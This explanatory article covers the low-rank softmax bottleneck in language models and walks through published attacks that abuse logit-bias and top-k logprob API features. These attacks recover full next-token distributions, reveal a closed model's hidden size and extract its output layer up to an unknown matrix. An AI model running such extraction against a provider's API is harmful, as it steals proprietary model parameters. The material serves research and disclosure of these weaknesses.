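# The low-rank structure of language model outputs and what it reveals about closed models

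## How a model's hidden size limits its output probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The vocabulary size, V, is often between 30,000 and 200,000. To generate text, the model computes V probabilities, picks a token (either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one), adds it to the text and repeats the process.

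A language model does nearly all the computation behind those V probabilities in a much smaller space. A neural network, now almost always a transformer, turns the text so far into a vector h of d numbers, called the hidden state. The hidden size d is typically a few thousand. Only the last step expands these d numbers into V numbers. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, has d = 1,024 and V = 248,320, according to *LM head & weight tying*, a chapter of an online tutorial, so its last step expands the vector by a factor of about 240. The expansion adds no information about the text, and V numbers computed from d numbers can't vary freely. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) named this limit the softmax bottleneck.

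### From hidden state to logprobs

The last step uses the output layer, a matrix W with V rows and d columns. (Papers also call it the unembedding matrix, the softmax matrix or the language-model head.) Each token i has a row w_i in W, and its score, or logit, is the dot product of w_i with the hidden state h. The vector of all logits is Wh. After training, W is the same for every prompt, and only h changes.

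Logits can be any real numbers, so the model passes them through a function called softmax to get probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad \ell = Wh$$

Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the scores sum to 1. The logarithm of p_i is the token's logprob:

$$\log p_i = \ell_i - \log \sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{\ell_j}$$

So a logprob is a logit minus one number, and that number is the same for every token in the vocabulary.

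People who use a closed model through an API (the interface through which other programs send it prompts) see only its outputs, not the hidden state, W or the raw logits. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reports that many APIs at the time returned top-k logprobs, the logprobs of only the k most likely tokens. Its cost estimates assume k = 5. Many APIs also had a logit bias option, which lets the user add a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Most did not return all V logprobs, probably because full outputs are large and expensive to send, and perhaps also to prevent abuse. Some algorithms get around the top-k limit, so we can suppose for now that an outsider has the logprob of every token.

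### Why the outputs fill at most d dimensions

The proof takes a few lines. Call the columns of W c_1, …, c_d; each is a list of V numbers. Multiplying W by h gives

$$Wh = h_1 c_1 + h_2 c_2 + \cdots + h_d c_d$$

For every prompt, the logits are a weighted sum of the same d columns, with the entries of h as the weights. These sums form a space of at most d dimensions (fewer if some columns are combinations of others). This space is the output subspace, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, it has at most 1,024 dimensions, within a logit space of 248,320.

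The limit holds however the network computes h, so putting a larger or better-designed network in front of the same W doesn't change it. Some models also add a fixed bias vector to the logits. This shifts the set of possible logits away from the origin but doesn't increase its dimension, as Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) note in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*.

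One complication is that APIs return logprobs, which don't fully determine the logits. Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by e^c, in both the numerator and the denominator, so the factor cancels. Logits of (1, 2, 3, 0) and (101, 102, 103, 100) therefore produce identical probabilities, and an outsider who sees only the probabilities can't tell which the model computed.

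That shared constant is also the only thing lost, as Yang and colleagues prove. The ratio p_j/p_k equals e^(ℓ_j − ℓ_k), so the probabilities determine the difference between any two logits. Two sets of logits that give the same probabilities can therefore differ only by the same number added to every logit.

Differences, then, are what to work with. Pick any token as a reference and subtract its logprob from the others. The result is a log-ratio:

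$$r_i = \log p_i - \log p_{\text{ref}} = \ell_i - \ell_{\text{ref}} = (w_i - w_{\text{ref}}) \cdot h$$

The unknown constant appears in both logprobs, so it cancels in their difference. Any d of these log-ratios form a vector r. Each is a fixed row times h, so r = Ah, where A is a d by d matrix that is the same for every prompt. Unless the chosen rows are linearly dependent, A is invertible and h = A⁻¹r. An outsider doesn't know A, so they can recover the hidden state from r only up to a linear map, which is the same for every prompt. The remaining V − 1 − d log-ratios are also fixed linear functions of h, and therefore of r.

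Finlayson and colleagues instead use the centred log-ratio, which subtracts the average of all V logprobs from each one. The geometry is equivalent, but the average requires logprobs for the whole vocabulary, while a log-ratio against a reference token needs only two. If the constant is left in, the logprobs can span up to d + 1 dimensions instead of d, because the constant shifts them along the direction in which all V entries are equal. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives this bound.

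### A model with four tokens

Suppose a toy model has V = 4 and d = 2, and a prompt produces the hidden state h = (1, 2).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Log-ratio against token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 8.7% | −2.44 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 23.7% | −1.44 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 64.4% | −0.44 | 3 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 3.2% | −3.44 | 0 |

For a hidden state (a, b), the log-ratios of tokens 1, 2 and 3 against token 4 are a, b and a + b. Three log-ratios could together be any point in three-dimensional space, but this model's always lie on one plane because the third is the sum of the first two.

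The hidden state h can also be computed from any two of the log-ratios. Those of tokens 1 and 2 are the two entries of h. Those of tokens 1 and 3 are 1 and 3, so the first entry of h is 1 and the second is 3 − 1 = 2.

Log-ratios of (1, 2, 5) correspond to an ordinary distribution, with probabilities of 1.7%, 4.6%, 93.0% and 0.6%. But the third log-ratio isn't the sum of the first two, so no hidden state, and therefore no prompt, can make this model produce that distribution. The model can get quite close with h = (3, 4), which gives logits of (3, 4, 7, 0) and probabilities of 1.7%, 4.7%, 93.5% and 0.09%. The three most likely tokens have almost exactly the right probabilities, but token 4 gets 0.09% instead of 0.6%. Text from the two distributions would differ by about one token in 185.

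The model can't match other targets as closely. The four rows of W are the corners of a square, and opposite corners have the same sum, which forces p₁p₂ = p₃p₄ for every prompt. If tokens 1 and 2 are equally likely, neither can have a probability above 25%. In real vocabularies, models tend to learn rows for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" that form a parallelogram, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution* (2023) uses these four words as its simple example of a structure that can keep a model from outputting the correct distribution. If a context calls for "king" or "woman" and rules out the other two, a single hidden state can't produce the right distribution, at least to the extent that the parallelogram is exact.

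### The bottleneck as a limit on expressiveness

Research on this limit began as a worry about what models can't express. Yang and colleagues imagined a table of the true logprobs of a language, with one row for every possible context and one column for every token. A softmax model with hidden size d can reproduce the table only if the table's rank (the number of dimensions its rows span) is at most d + 1, and at the time d was in the hundreds. They conjectured, on informal grounds, that the rank is enormous. "North" is often followed by "Korea" in an article on international politics but hardly ever in a textbook on American domestic history, and such dependence on context should need many dimensions. A low rank would also mean that a few hundred basic components generate all meanings, and linguists know of no such components.

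Making d as large as V would remove the limit at a ruinous cost in parameters. Their alternative, the mixture of softmaxes, has the network produce several hidden vectors for each context, runs a softmax on each of them with the same W, and averages the resulting probabilities with weights that also depend on the context:

$$p_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k)_i$$

A mixture of softmaxes averages several probability distributions after the exponentials, so the logarithm of the result is no longer linear in the hidden vectors, and the rank of the log-probabilities can rise far above d. Averaging the hidden vectors *before* the softmax produces a single h again and doesn't raise the rank, so this version served as a useful control.

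On the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus with V = 10,000, the measured rank was 400 for an ordinary model with d = 400, 280 for the control with d = 280, and 9,981 for a mixture of 15 softmaxes, also with d = 280. The mixture also lowered perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, from 57.3 for the strongest comparable baseline to 54.4. On a much larger corpus of a billion words, perplexity fell from 42.8 to 37.1. The mixture brought no improvement for models that predict single characters, where the vocabulary is too small for d to be a constraint, which is decent evidence that the gains came from the higher rank. Training the mixture was usually two to three times slower.

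Other replacements for softmax followed, including *Sigsoftmax* (2018) and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019). None displaced softmax. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that most modern language models have the bottleneck.

The conjecture about language itself has also been challenged. Yang and colleagues couldn't test it directly because they had no access to the true distribution. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) provides a more direct test. It uses next-token distributions estimated from text and measures how well a softmax over low-rank logits can fit them when the hidden states are unconstrained. The error is far below that of even the largest trained models in the comparison, which suggests that the bottleneck isn't what keeps those models from matching the data. But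 the test covered about 84,000 examples, while training involved some 300 billion predictions, and a small table is easier to fit at low rank than a huge one. The paper leaves open whether the result holds at larger scale.

### Tokens that can never rank first

A narrower worry is that the geometry of W could prevent some tokens from ever being the single most likely output. If token 3's row in the toy model moves from (1, 1) to (0.3, 0.3), it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three rows. Its logit is then 0.3 times that of token 1 plus 0.3 times that of token 2 plus 0.4 times that of token 4. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so for every hidden state some other token has a logit at least as high. Token 3 can therefore never be the single most likely token, and its probability can never exceed one half.

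Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved the general version. If a token's row of W lies strictly inside the convex hull of all the rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them, its probability is capped by that of some token on the surface. They looked for such interior words in small language models they trained with d of 50, 100 and 200. In the ordinary softmax model with d = 50, the 500 best-placed interior words reached a top probability of only 0.004% on average, against 44% for words not marked as interior. The effect on overall performance was small. When they mixed in a simple three-word frequency model wherever an interior word was likely to follow, test perplexity fell from 646 to 307 on interior words but only from 67.4 to 67.0 overall. Their method for finding interior words was approximate, and they tuned its threshold to flag at least 1,000 of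 them, so the number of interior words is less informative than the probabilities.

They describe the effect as distinct from the softmax bottleneck because it comes from the arrangement of the rows, not the number of dimensions. That seems only partly right. With d = V − 1 and rows in general position, every row is a corner of the hull, so no token can be interior. A smaller d makes interior tokens possible, and the arrangement of the rows determines which tokens are interior.

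Grivas and colleagues tested models in actual use, checking for each token whether any hidden state scores it above all others. This condition is a set of V − 1 linear inequalities, and a standard optimisation method either finds a solution or proves that there is none. Running that method for a whole vocabulary was too slow, so they tried a quick search first. The search started with h equal to the token's own row. Whenever another token scored higher, it reflected h across the boundary where the two tie and checked again. They used the exact method only for tokens where the search failed to find a solution.

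Grivas and colleagues found no unreachable tokens in 7 language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, mostly single characters and tokenizer artifacts. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more language models and also found none. Unreachable tokens become less likely as the hidden size d grows. With 10,000 tokens and random weights, Grivas and colleagues expect none once d passes about 30.

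Although nearly every token can rank first, many complete orderings of the vocabulary can't occur. With four tokens and two dimensions, at most 12 of the 24 orderings can occur, whatever the weights. The toy model allows only 8 because opposite sides of its square are parallel.

### Where the error goes

Godey and Artzi take this point furthest, arguing that a softmax model with d of at least 2 can in principle identify the correct most likely token and match its probability to any precision. Two dimensions are enough because all V rows can sit on a circle, where each is a corner of the polygon they form, and a long enough h pointing at one row brings its token's probability arbitrarily close to 1. Godey and Artzi therefore look for the bottleneck's harm in training, where the gradient for V logits must pass back through d dimensions.

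*The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the argument from one token to the m most likely tokens. It proves that even a randomly initialised W can get those probabilities right for rather large m, and reports experiments on random and trained matrices that agree. It also bounds the number of probabilities that any W, however well trained, can specify. That number cannot be much above d, because the hidden state has d adjustable numbers and so can in general meet d independent conditions, which fixes the relative probabilities of d + 1 tokens. The difficulty is to do that without also raising other tokens' probabilities. The bottleneck is probably not a serious handicap for a large model today, since d is in the thousands and the number of plausible next tokens is usually far smaller.

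The model can't independently control the probabilities of the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Errors in these probabilities matter little, because text generators commonly exclude tokens below some probability threshold. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) treats the hidden-size bottleneck as one source of such errors and shows how to use W to identify the tokens that the bottleneck may have affected.

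Unlikely tokens matter little to a reader of the text, but a list of logprobs gives their values just as it does for likely tokens. In the toy model, telling h = (3, 4) apart from the unreachable distribution would take hundreds of sampled tokens. The logprobs distinguish them immediately, because the log-ratio between tokens 3 and 4 is 7 in one case and 5 in the other. In a model with V = 100,000 and d = 4,096, every output obeys 95,903 independent linear equations, up to rounding, whatever the prompt. The number of equations reveals d, which developers now often keep confidential, according to a LessWrong post on inferring the model dimension of API-protected models. The coefficients depend only on W, so they differ between models and can be used to identify them. The d log-ratios that remain free determine the hidden state, up to a linear map, and the hidden state is everything the network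 passes on about the prompt when it predicts the next token.

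## Recovering full next-token probabilities from a restricted API

The equations in the previous section need logprobs for thousands of tokens, but in early 2024 OpenAI's API returned them for at most the five most likely tokens at each position (OpenAI, *Using logprobs*, 2023). Users could also apply a logit bias between −100 and 100 to at most 300 tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) records these limits and shows how to get around them. OpenAI has since changed the rules, so the methods below apply to the API as it was then.

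A logit bias of −100 in effect bans a token, and a bias of 100 in effect forces the model to produce it. Researchers also used the bias to read the logprobs of particular tokens. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) compared models by the logprobs they gave to candidate answers. Google's APIs let the researchers name up to four tokens and returned their logprobs. OpenAI's API had no such option, so for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the researchers added a bias of 100 to every candidate to push the candidates into the list of logprobs the API returned.

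Adding the same number to every candidate's logit leaves the differences between their logprobs unchanged, so the candidates can still be compared. But the returned values are no longer the model's original logprobs, and recovering those takes one more step.

### Correcting for the bias

The API returned logprobs, and it applied the softmax after adding the bias. Raising one token's logit by a bias B also raises the total that divides every probability, so the token's logprob rises by less than B, and by an amount that depends on all the other tokens. Subtracting B therefore doesn't recover the original logprob. If the API returned logits, it would be enough to add 100 to five tokens at a time, read off their logits, and subtract 100.

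The way around this is to leave one token unbiased and read its logprob in the same call. Let R be the likeliest token for the prompt, and let primes mark the values that come back from a call with a bias. If token i gets the bias B and R gets none, then

$$\log p'_i = \ell_i + B - \log Z', \qquad \log p'_R = \ell_R - \log Z'$$

where Z′ is the sum of all the exponentials after the bias. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the unknown Z′. Since ℓ_i − ℓ_R is the log-ratio log p_i − log p_R, that leaves

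$$\log p_i = \log p'_i - B - \log p'_R + \log p_R$$

The last term, log p_R, comes from one extra call with no bias at all.

Suppose p_R = 0.5, p_i = 0.001 and B = 10. The bias multiplies token i's weight by e^10, about 22,026, which raises it from 0.001 to 22.03 and the total from 1 to 23.03. After normalization, p′_i = 0.957 and p′_R = 0.0217, so the API would return logprobs of −0.044 and −3.830. Since log p_R is −0.693, the formula gives −0.044 − 10 + 3.830 − 0.693 = −6.907, which is the logarithm of 0.001 up to rounding.

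The likeliest token makes a good reference because it stays in the top five when four other tokens jump above it. Each call therefore gives four new values, or k − 1 in general for an API that returns the top k. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 calls. Finlayson and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues arrived at this method independently. (The formula printed in Carlini and colleagues has a sign slip: the bias should be added to the difference between the reference token's logprob and the other token's, not subtracted from it.)

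The bias has to be large enough to raise an unlikely token above nearly all others. The maximum allowed bias of 100 was enough. Carlini and colleagues report that, for most models and the prompts they used, every token's logit was within 100 of the top one.

Someone who wants distributions for many prompts can get more values from each call. Carlini and colleagues give one token x a bias large enough that the model writes it several times in a row, and give four other tokens a smaller bias that brings them into the top five without beating x. The API then returns five logprobs at each generated position, and x serves as the reference. Both biases now enter the formula, but they are known. If the model writes m tokens, one call gives 4m values, four for each of m prompts: the original text, the original followed by x, the original followed by x twice, and so on.

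This matters because APIs charge by the token. Each call to gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven tokens of overhead. With a one-token prompt and one output token, a call used nine tokens to recover four values, or 2.25 tokens per value. With m = 10 output tokens, it used 18 tokens to recover 40 values, or 0.45 tokens per value. An even cheaper method relied on the API returning logprobs for every prompt token, but OpenAI had already removed that feature.

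### Why five values per call is worse than four

None of the five slots has to go to a reference token, whose original probability is already known. Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* starts with the simplest version of this approach, which biases one token at a time and takes V calls, then generalises it to k tokens per call.

Suppose the bias goes to k tokens, which then fill all k slots, and let S′ be the sum of their returned probabilities. The remaining 1 − S′ belongs to all the tokens that didn't get the bias. That leftover probability does the job of the reference token, because the bias shrinks it by the same factor as it would shrink R. Dividing out the bias and rescaling so that everything sums to 1 gives

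$$p_i = \frac{p'_i \, e^{-B}}{1 - S' + e^{-B} S'}$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side is known, so each call recovers k values instead of k − 1. With the earlier numbers, S′ = p′_i = 0.957, and the formula gives the correct value, 0.001.

The formula becomes unreliable at large B because it depends on 1 − S′, which shrinks toward zero. At B = 10 this term is 0.043, which is easy to measure. At B = 20 it is about 0.000002, so an error of one millionth in the biased token's returned probability can change the estimate of p_i from 0.001 to 0.0019. At B = 100 it is less than one part in 10^40. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so S′ rounds to exactly 1 and the term becomes 0. The formula then reduces to p_i = p′_i/S′, which wrongly assigns all the probability to the k biased tokens.

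Using a reference token avoids this problem because it doesn't require subtracting a number close to 1 from 1 to find a tiny number. The API reports log p′_R directly. Its value is −13.785 at B = 20 and around −94 at B = 100, and a computer can easily store either. An error of one millionth in that logprob produces an error of one millionth in log p_i, whatever the bias.

A smaller bias would make the direct formula usable, but some tokens would then miss the top five. The right bias differs for each token and depends on the value being measured. Carlini and colleagues describe two approaches to this problem from other work at the time. The software package openlogprobs starts with a low bias for the whole vocabulary, then raises it for tokens that haven't appeared yet. Hayase and colleagues start with a rough estimate of each logit and set the bias to cancel that estimate.

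When Carlini and colleagues tested the direct formula, it needed more calls than the reference-token method and was less precise. In theory it needs 0.2 calls per logit, compared with 0.25 for the reference-token method. In practice it needed 0.64, because they sometimes had to adjust the bias and repeat the call. The logits it recovered agreed with the true ones to 11.5 bits, compared with 23.0 for the other method.

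Both formulas are special cases of a more general fact, which Carlini and colleagues also work out. For any choice of biases b, a returned logprob a_i satisfies

$$\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{b_j} e^{\ell_j} = e^{b_i - a_i} \, e^{\ell_i}$$

This is a linear equation in the unknowns e^(ℓ_j), since the user knows the biases and the logprob. So V − 1 suitable answers determine all the logits up to the usual constant, even if the user can't fully control which biases the API applies or which tokens it returns. For a vocabulary of 100,000, this would mean solving a linear system with 100,000 unknowns for each prompt, but the reference-token method uses biases that make the system trivial to solve.

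### When the API returns a single logprob

Carlini and colleagues also asked how much an API could be restricted before these methods stopped working. They considered an API that returns only the logprob of the most likely token and allows only biases of −1 and 0. A bias of −1 can't make an unlikely token the most likely one, so the API never returns that token's logprob.

It still leaks. Lowering token t's logit by 1 shrinks its share of the total, and every other token becomes slightly more likely, including the top one. Call the top token's logprob y without the bias and y′ with it. The bias removes a fraction (1 − 1/e)p_t of the total, about 63% of token t's probability, so

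$$y - y' = \log\left(1 - (1 - 1/e)\,p_t\right), \qquad p_t = \frac{1 - e^{\,y - y'}}{1 - 1/e}$$

One call without a bias and one call for each token recover the whole distribution. (The main text of the paper calls the result a logprob, but the derivation in its appendix shows that it's a probability.)

In the running example, lowering the token with probability 0.001 moves the top token from 0.5 to about 0.50032, which is measurable. But most tokens in a large vocabulary are far less likely than that. For a token with a probability of one in a hundred million, the top token's logprob changes by about 6 × 10⁻⁹, roughly a tenth of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 0.69. If the server computes in that format, the effect disappears. Unsurprisingly, this method was the least precise of those Carlini and colleagues compared, at 6.1 bits.

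### Searching without any logprobs

An API can also return only text, without logprobs. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao et al., 2023) showed that a user can still recover the next-token probabilities with a logit bias if the API lets them set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always output its most likely token.

The smallest bias that makes token i win equals the gap between its original logit and the top token's, because at that bias the two logits are equal. In the example, the gap is log(0.5/0.001) = 6.21. A binary search from 0 to 100 first tries 50, and token i wins, so the gap is below 50. Token i wins again at 25, 12.5 and 6.25 but loses at 3.125, so the gap is between 3.125 and 6.25. Five more tries narrow the range to between 6.15 and 6.25. Each call halves the interval, so a precision of one millionth takes 27 calls.

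Morris and colleagues start from a tiny bias and double it until the token becomes the model's top choice, then repeatedly halve the search range. This takes V calls for each bit of precision. They tested the search on an API simulated with a local copy of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and compared it with sampling many outputs and counting. They wanted the distributions for reconstructing hidden prompts, and the search gave useful results with fewer calls than sampling. Much of the information they needed was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which almost never appear in random samples.

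The search fails when a token's logit is below the top one by more than the maximum bias, because raising that token alone can't make it the most likely. Adding negative biases to the leading tokens extends the range to at most twice the maximum bias. Beyond that, there is no efficient way to learn about the token's logit from text alone.

The larger inefficiency is that each call answers a single yes-or-no question, although the API allowed biases on 300 tokens at once. Carlini and colleagues put all 300 to use. Suppose a call applies a bias b_j to each of many tokens and token w comes out. Then w beat all of the others, so

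$$\ell_w + b_w \ge \ell_j + b_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

and one call gives up to 300 inequalities. Their method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the gap between each token's logit and the top one. After every call it combines all the inequalities so far and tightens the bounds. This could be a slow optimisation problem, but each inequality limits the difference between two unknowns, which makes the task equivalent to finding shortest paths in a network, and a standard algorithm does that quickly.

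The natural way to choose the biases is to set them so that all the tokens would be tied if each logit were at the middle of its current interval. This works, at 5.4 calls per logit, but the bounds tighten slowly because the model hardly ever outputs the reference token. The reference token's position is known exactly, while each of the 300 others could be well above its midpoint, and at least one nearly always is.

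The fix is to lower the biases on the other tokens until all the outcomes are about equally likely. With 300 tokens, this means setting each bias so that a token beats the reference only if its logit is in the top 2% or so of its interval. If the logits are equally likely to be anywhere in their intervals, the chance that none of the 300 beats the reference is then about 1 in 301. When a token does win, its logit must be in the top 2% of its interval, which the ordinary search would take five or six steps to establish. This version recovered 18.0 bits at 3.7 calls per logit.

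Carlini and colleagues also calculated the minimum number of calls any method would need. A call with 300 possible answers gives at most log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. Determining a logit to precision ε within a range of 100 takes log₂(100/ε) bits. Dividing the bits needed by the bits per call gives a minimum of about 3.0 calls per logit at the precision they reached, close to the 3.7 their method uses.

### What the methods cost

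Carlini and colleagues measured precision as the average number of bits on which the true and recovered logits agree. The values in the last column come from multiplication, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Method | What the API returns | Bits of precision | Calls per logit | Calls per full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top-5 logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Direct formula | Top-5 logprobs | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
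| Bias of −1 or 0 | Top-1 logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | Text only | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Parallel search from midpoints | Text only | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Parallel search with balanced outcomes | Text only | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, and the reference-token method recovers nearly all of them. Without logprobs, the best method is about 15 times more expensive and five bits less precise. This makes it much harder to recover thousands of distributions, but not impossible.

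An error in the seventh bit is a serious problem when looking for exact linear relations among 100,000 numbers, though it is harmless for a rough estimate of a word's probability.

### From V calls to d

All of these methods need a number of calls proportional to V, because they treat the vocabulary's logits as V unrelated numbers. The proof of the lower bound of 3.0 calls also assumes that the logits are independent, and that they are spread evenly over the range. Carlini and colleagues call this unrealistic because real logits cluster. A bigger departure from independence is that a model with hidden size d has only d free numbers per prompt, which Finlayson and colleagues used to reduce the number of calls.

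First, collect the full output for d different prompts, using any of the methods above, and convert each to log-ratios against a reference token. This time the reference has to be the same token for every prompt. As long as the d outputs are linearly independent, they span the output subspace, and every future output is a weighted sum of them. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix M, with V − 1 rows and d columns. For a new prompt with log-ratios r there is exactly one list of weights x such that

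$$r = Mx$$

There are d weights, so d log-ratios are enough to find them. The user measures d tokens and the reference token, takes the corresponding d rows of M, and solves the resulting d equations for the weights x. Multiplying all of M by x then gives the log-ratio of every token without further API calls. Exponentiating these log-ratios and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives the probabilities.

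The toy model from the previous section, with V = 4 and d = 2, gives an example. Suppose a user has stored the log-ratios for two prompts, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 0, 1). For a third prompt they measure only the log-ratios of tokens 1 and 2, and get 3 and 4. The weights on the two stored prompts must satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 3 and 2x₁ = 4, so x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The log-ratio of token 3 must then be 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. This is correct because the third log-ratio in this model is always the sum of the first two, though the user didn't need to know that rule or anything else about W.

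If the model adds a fixed bias vector to its logits, the user needs one more stored output and one more measured token. Measuring somewhat more than d tokens and taking the best fit also helps, since small measurement errors can grow when the chosen rows of M are nearly linearly dependent. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same for their general system of equations, where extra answers improve the precision.

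Finlayson and colleagues estimated these figures for a model resembling gpt-3.5-turbo, with V = 100,000, d = 4,096 and top-5 logprobs. The middle column is the number of API calls needed to recover one full output, and the last is the price of recovering the d full outputs that span the subspace.

| Method | Calls per output | Price of the subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Search without logprobs | 800,000 | $16,384 |
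| Direct formula | 20,000 | $410 |
| Reference token | 25,000 | $512 |
| Reference token, when servers answer the same query differently | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Shortcut, once the subspace is known | 800 | – |

These are rough estimates, and some are optimistic. The drop from 20,000 calls to 800 assumes the direct formula, which recovers five values per call but is unstable. With a reference token, the drop is from 25,000 calls to 1,024. The ratio is about 24 in both cases because it equals V/d. For Pythia-70m, a small open model with a much smaller hidden size, it would be about 100.

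The figure of 800,000 calls per output for the search without logprobs seems too low. It results from taking the number of halvings needed to get from 100 to one millionth as 8, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The correct number is the base-2 logarithm, 26.6, because each step halves the interval. That makes about 2.7 million calls per output and some $54,000 for the subspace. The parallel search needs 370,000 calls per output, so at the same price per call the subspace would cost around $7,600, at somewhat lower precision.

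The shortcut saves nothing for someone who wants 4,096 distributions or fewer, because the first 4,096 outputs have to be recovered the slow way, which takes about 102 million calls. After that, each new output costs half a cent instead of twelve and a half. The total falls from 250 million calls to 108 million for 10,000 distributions, and from 2.5 billion to about 200 million for 100,000. Finlayson and colleagues point out that only one person has to do the expensive part, since anyone can reuse the stored outputs, at least until the provider changes W.

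Sharing the subspace also makes withholding logprobs less protective. A user who knows the subspace but gets only text back needs the logits of about 4,096 tokens, which takes some 15,000 calls with the parallel search. That is fewer than the 25,000 calls needed by a user who gets top-5 logprobs but doesn't know the subspace.

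## Extracting the output layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models

The matrix M in the previous section holds d full outputs side by side. Each output is the model's output layer, W, times a hidden state, so M is W (with the reference token's row subtracted from every row) times a d by d matrix whose columns are the d hidden states. Whoever collected M doesn't know those hidden states and so can't undo the multiplication. Carlini and colleagues used this relation to build an attack that also finds d, copes with rounding errors, and worked on models that OpenAI was selling on 1 January 2024.

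### Finding d

The attacker sends n random prompts, with n larger than any plausible hidden dimension d, and recovers the full output for each through the API. They convert the outputs to log-ratios against one fixed token and use them as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where H holds the n unknown hidden states, so the rank of Q is at most d. It equals d unless the hidden states or the columns of W span fewer than d dimensions.

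With perfect measurements the attacker could simply compute the rank. But tiny rounding errors make every column slightly independent of the others, so the exact rank of a real Q is nearly always as large as its shape allows. The attacker needs the numerical rank instead, which a singular value decomposition provides. It writes Q as a product of three matrices:

$$Q = U \Sigma T^\top$$

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space of outputs. The first is the direction along which the n outputs extend furthest, and each later column is the direction along which they extend furthest among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values, which measure how far the outputs extend along each direction. T (usually written V, which here means the vocabulary size) gives how much of each direction every output contains. If the outputs fill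 exactly d dimensions, only the first d singular values are above zero. Errors turn the zeros into small positive numbers, usually far smaller than the first d values.

The attacker divides each singular value by the next one and takes the position of the largest ratio as d. In the toy model, the hidden states (1, 2), (1, 0) and (3, 4) give log-ratios of (1, 2, 3), (1, 0, 1) and (3, 4, 7), and the singular values of this matrix are 9.44, 0.90 and 0. If a measurement error turns the 7 into 7.001, the third singular value becomes 0.00024 and the exact rank rises to 3. But the first ratio is about 10 and the second about 3,800, so d is still 2. Using the largest difference instead would wrongly give d = 1, because the biggest drop is from 9.44 to 0.90.

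Carlini and colleagues illustrate the method on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with d = 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every singular value is sizeable, and the attacker learns only that d is at least the number of prompts. Each prompt beyond 2,048 adds only a tiny singular value. An attacker who doesn't know d can therefore keep adding prompts until a sharp drop appears in the singular values.

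Any set of slightly more than d tokens is normally enough to find d, which reduces the number of logits needed from about dV for the whole vocabulary to about d². For d = 1,024 and V = 100,000, that is about one million logits instead of 100 million.

### Why the layer comes with an unknown matrix

The same decomposition yields the output layer. Keep the first d columns of U and T and the first d singular values, and multiply Q = WH by T on the right:

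$$U\Sigma = W(HT) = WG$$

G is a d by d matrix that is unknown because H is unknown. The result is the same kind of object as M, but it is more precise because it uses more than d outputs.

In the toy model, one possible G changes the rows of W from (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) to (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0). If the hidden state also changes from (1, 2) to (−1, 2), the logits are still 1, 2, 3 and 0. The third row is still the sum of the first two, because multiplying by G preserves every linear relation between rows. But it can change their lengths and the angles between them. The rows for tokens 1 and 2 were perpendicular and are now 45 degrees apart, so an attacker can't use angles between the extracted rows to judge which tokens the model treats as similar.

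G has d² entries and W has dV, so the unknown share is d/V. That is about 13% for Meta's LLaMA 7B (d = 4,096, V = 32,000) and about 4% for a model with the same d and a vocabulary of 100,000.

Further queries can't remove the ambiguity, because two transformers with different output layers can give identical answers to every prompt. Each layer of a transformer reads the hidden vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. For any invertible d by d matrix S, a second model could multiply everything its layers write by S, and multiply by S⁻¹ whenever a layer reads. Its layers would then work with the same numbers as the original's, and its final hidden state would be Sh instead of h. If its output layer is WS⁻¹ instead of W, its logits are WS⁻¹Sh = Wh, the same as the original's.

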